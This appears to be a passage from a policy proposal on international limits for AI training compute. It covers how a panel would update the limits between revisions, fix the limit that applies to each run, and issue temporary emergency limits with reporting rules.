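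Between revisions, the body could let an old limit lapse, keep it in force, or adjust it by formula. If the limit lapsed, a government that wanted no limit would only have to delay the vote. If it stayed in force, efficiency gains would loosen it in practice. A formula could divide the limit by three each year until the panel replaced it. If the true value of *g* were 10, the limit would be more than three times too high after a year. If *g* were 2, it would be a third too low, and governments would have to file some unnecessary reports.

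Each run also needs to be judged against one fixed limit. This could be the limit in force when the company notifies its own government, as long as training starts within six months. Without that deadline, companies could file notices for runs they had barely planned in order to lock in a higher limit.

Sometimes six months will be too long to wait. If a new method cut the compute needed for a dangerous capability by a factor of ten, the panel could issue an emergency limit that takes effect at once and lapses after three months, like a WHO recommendation. The panel could renew it once, and after that governments would have to vote. Runs already in progress would follow the 30-day reporting rule from Country A's example.
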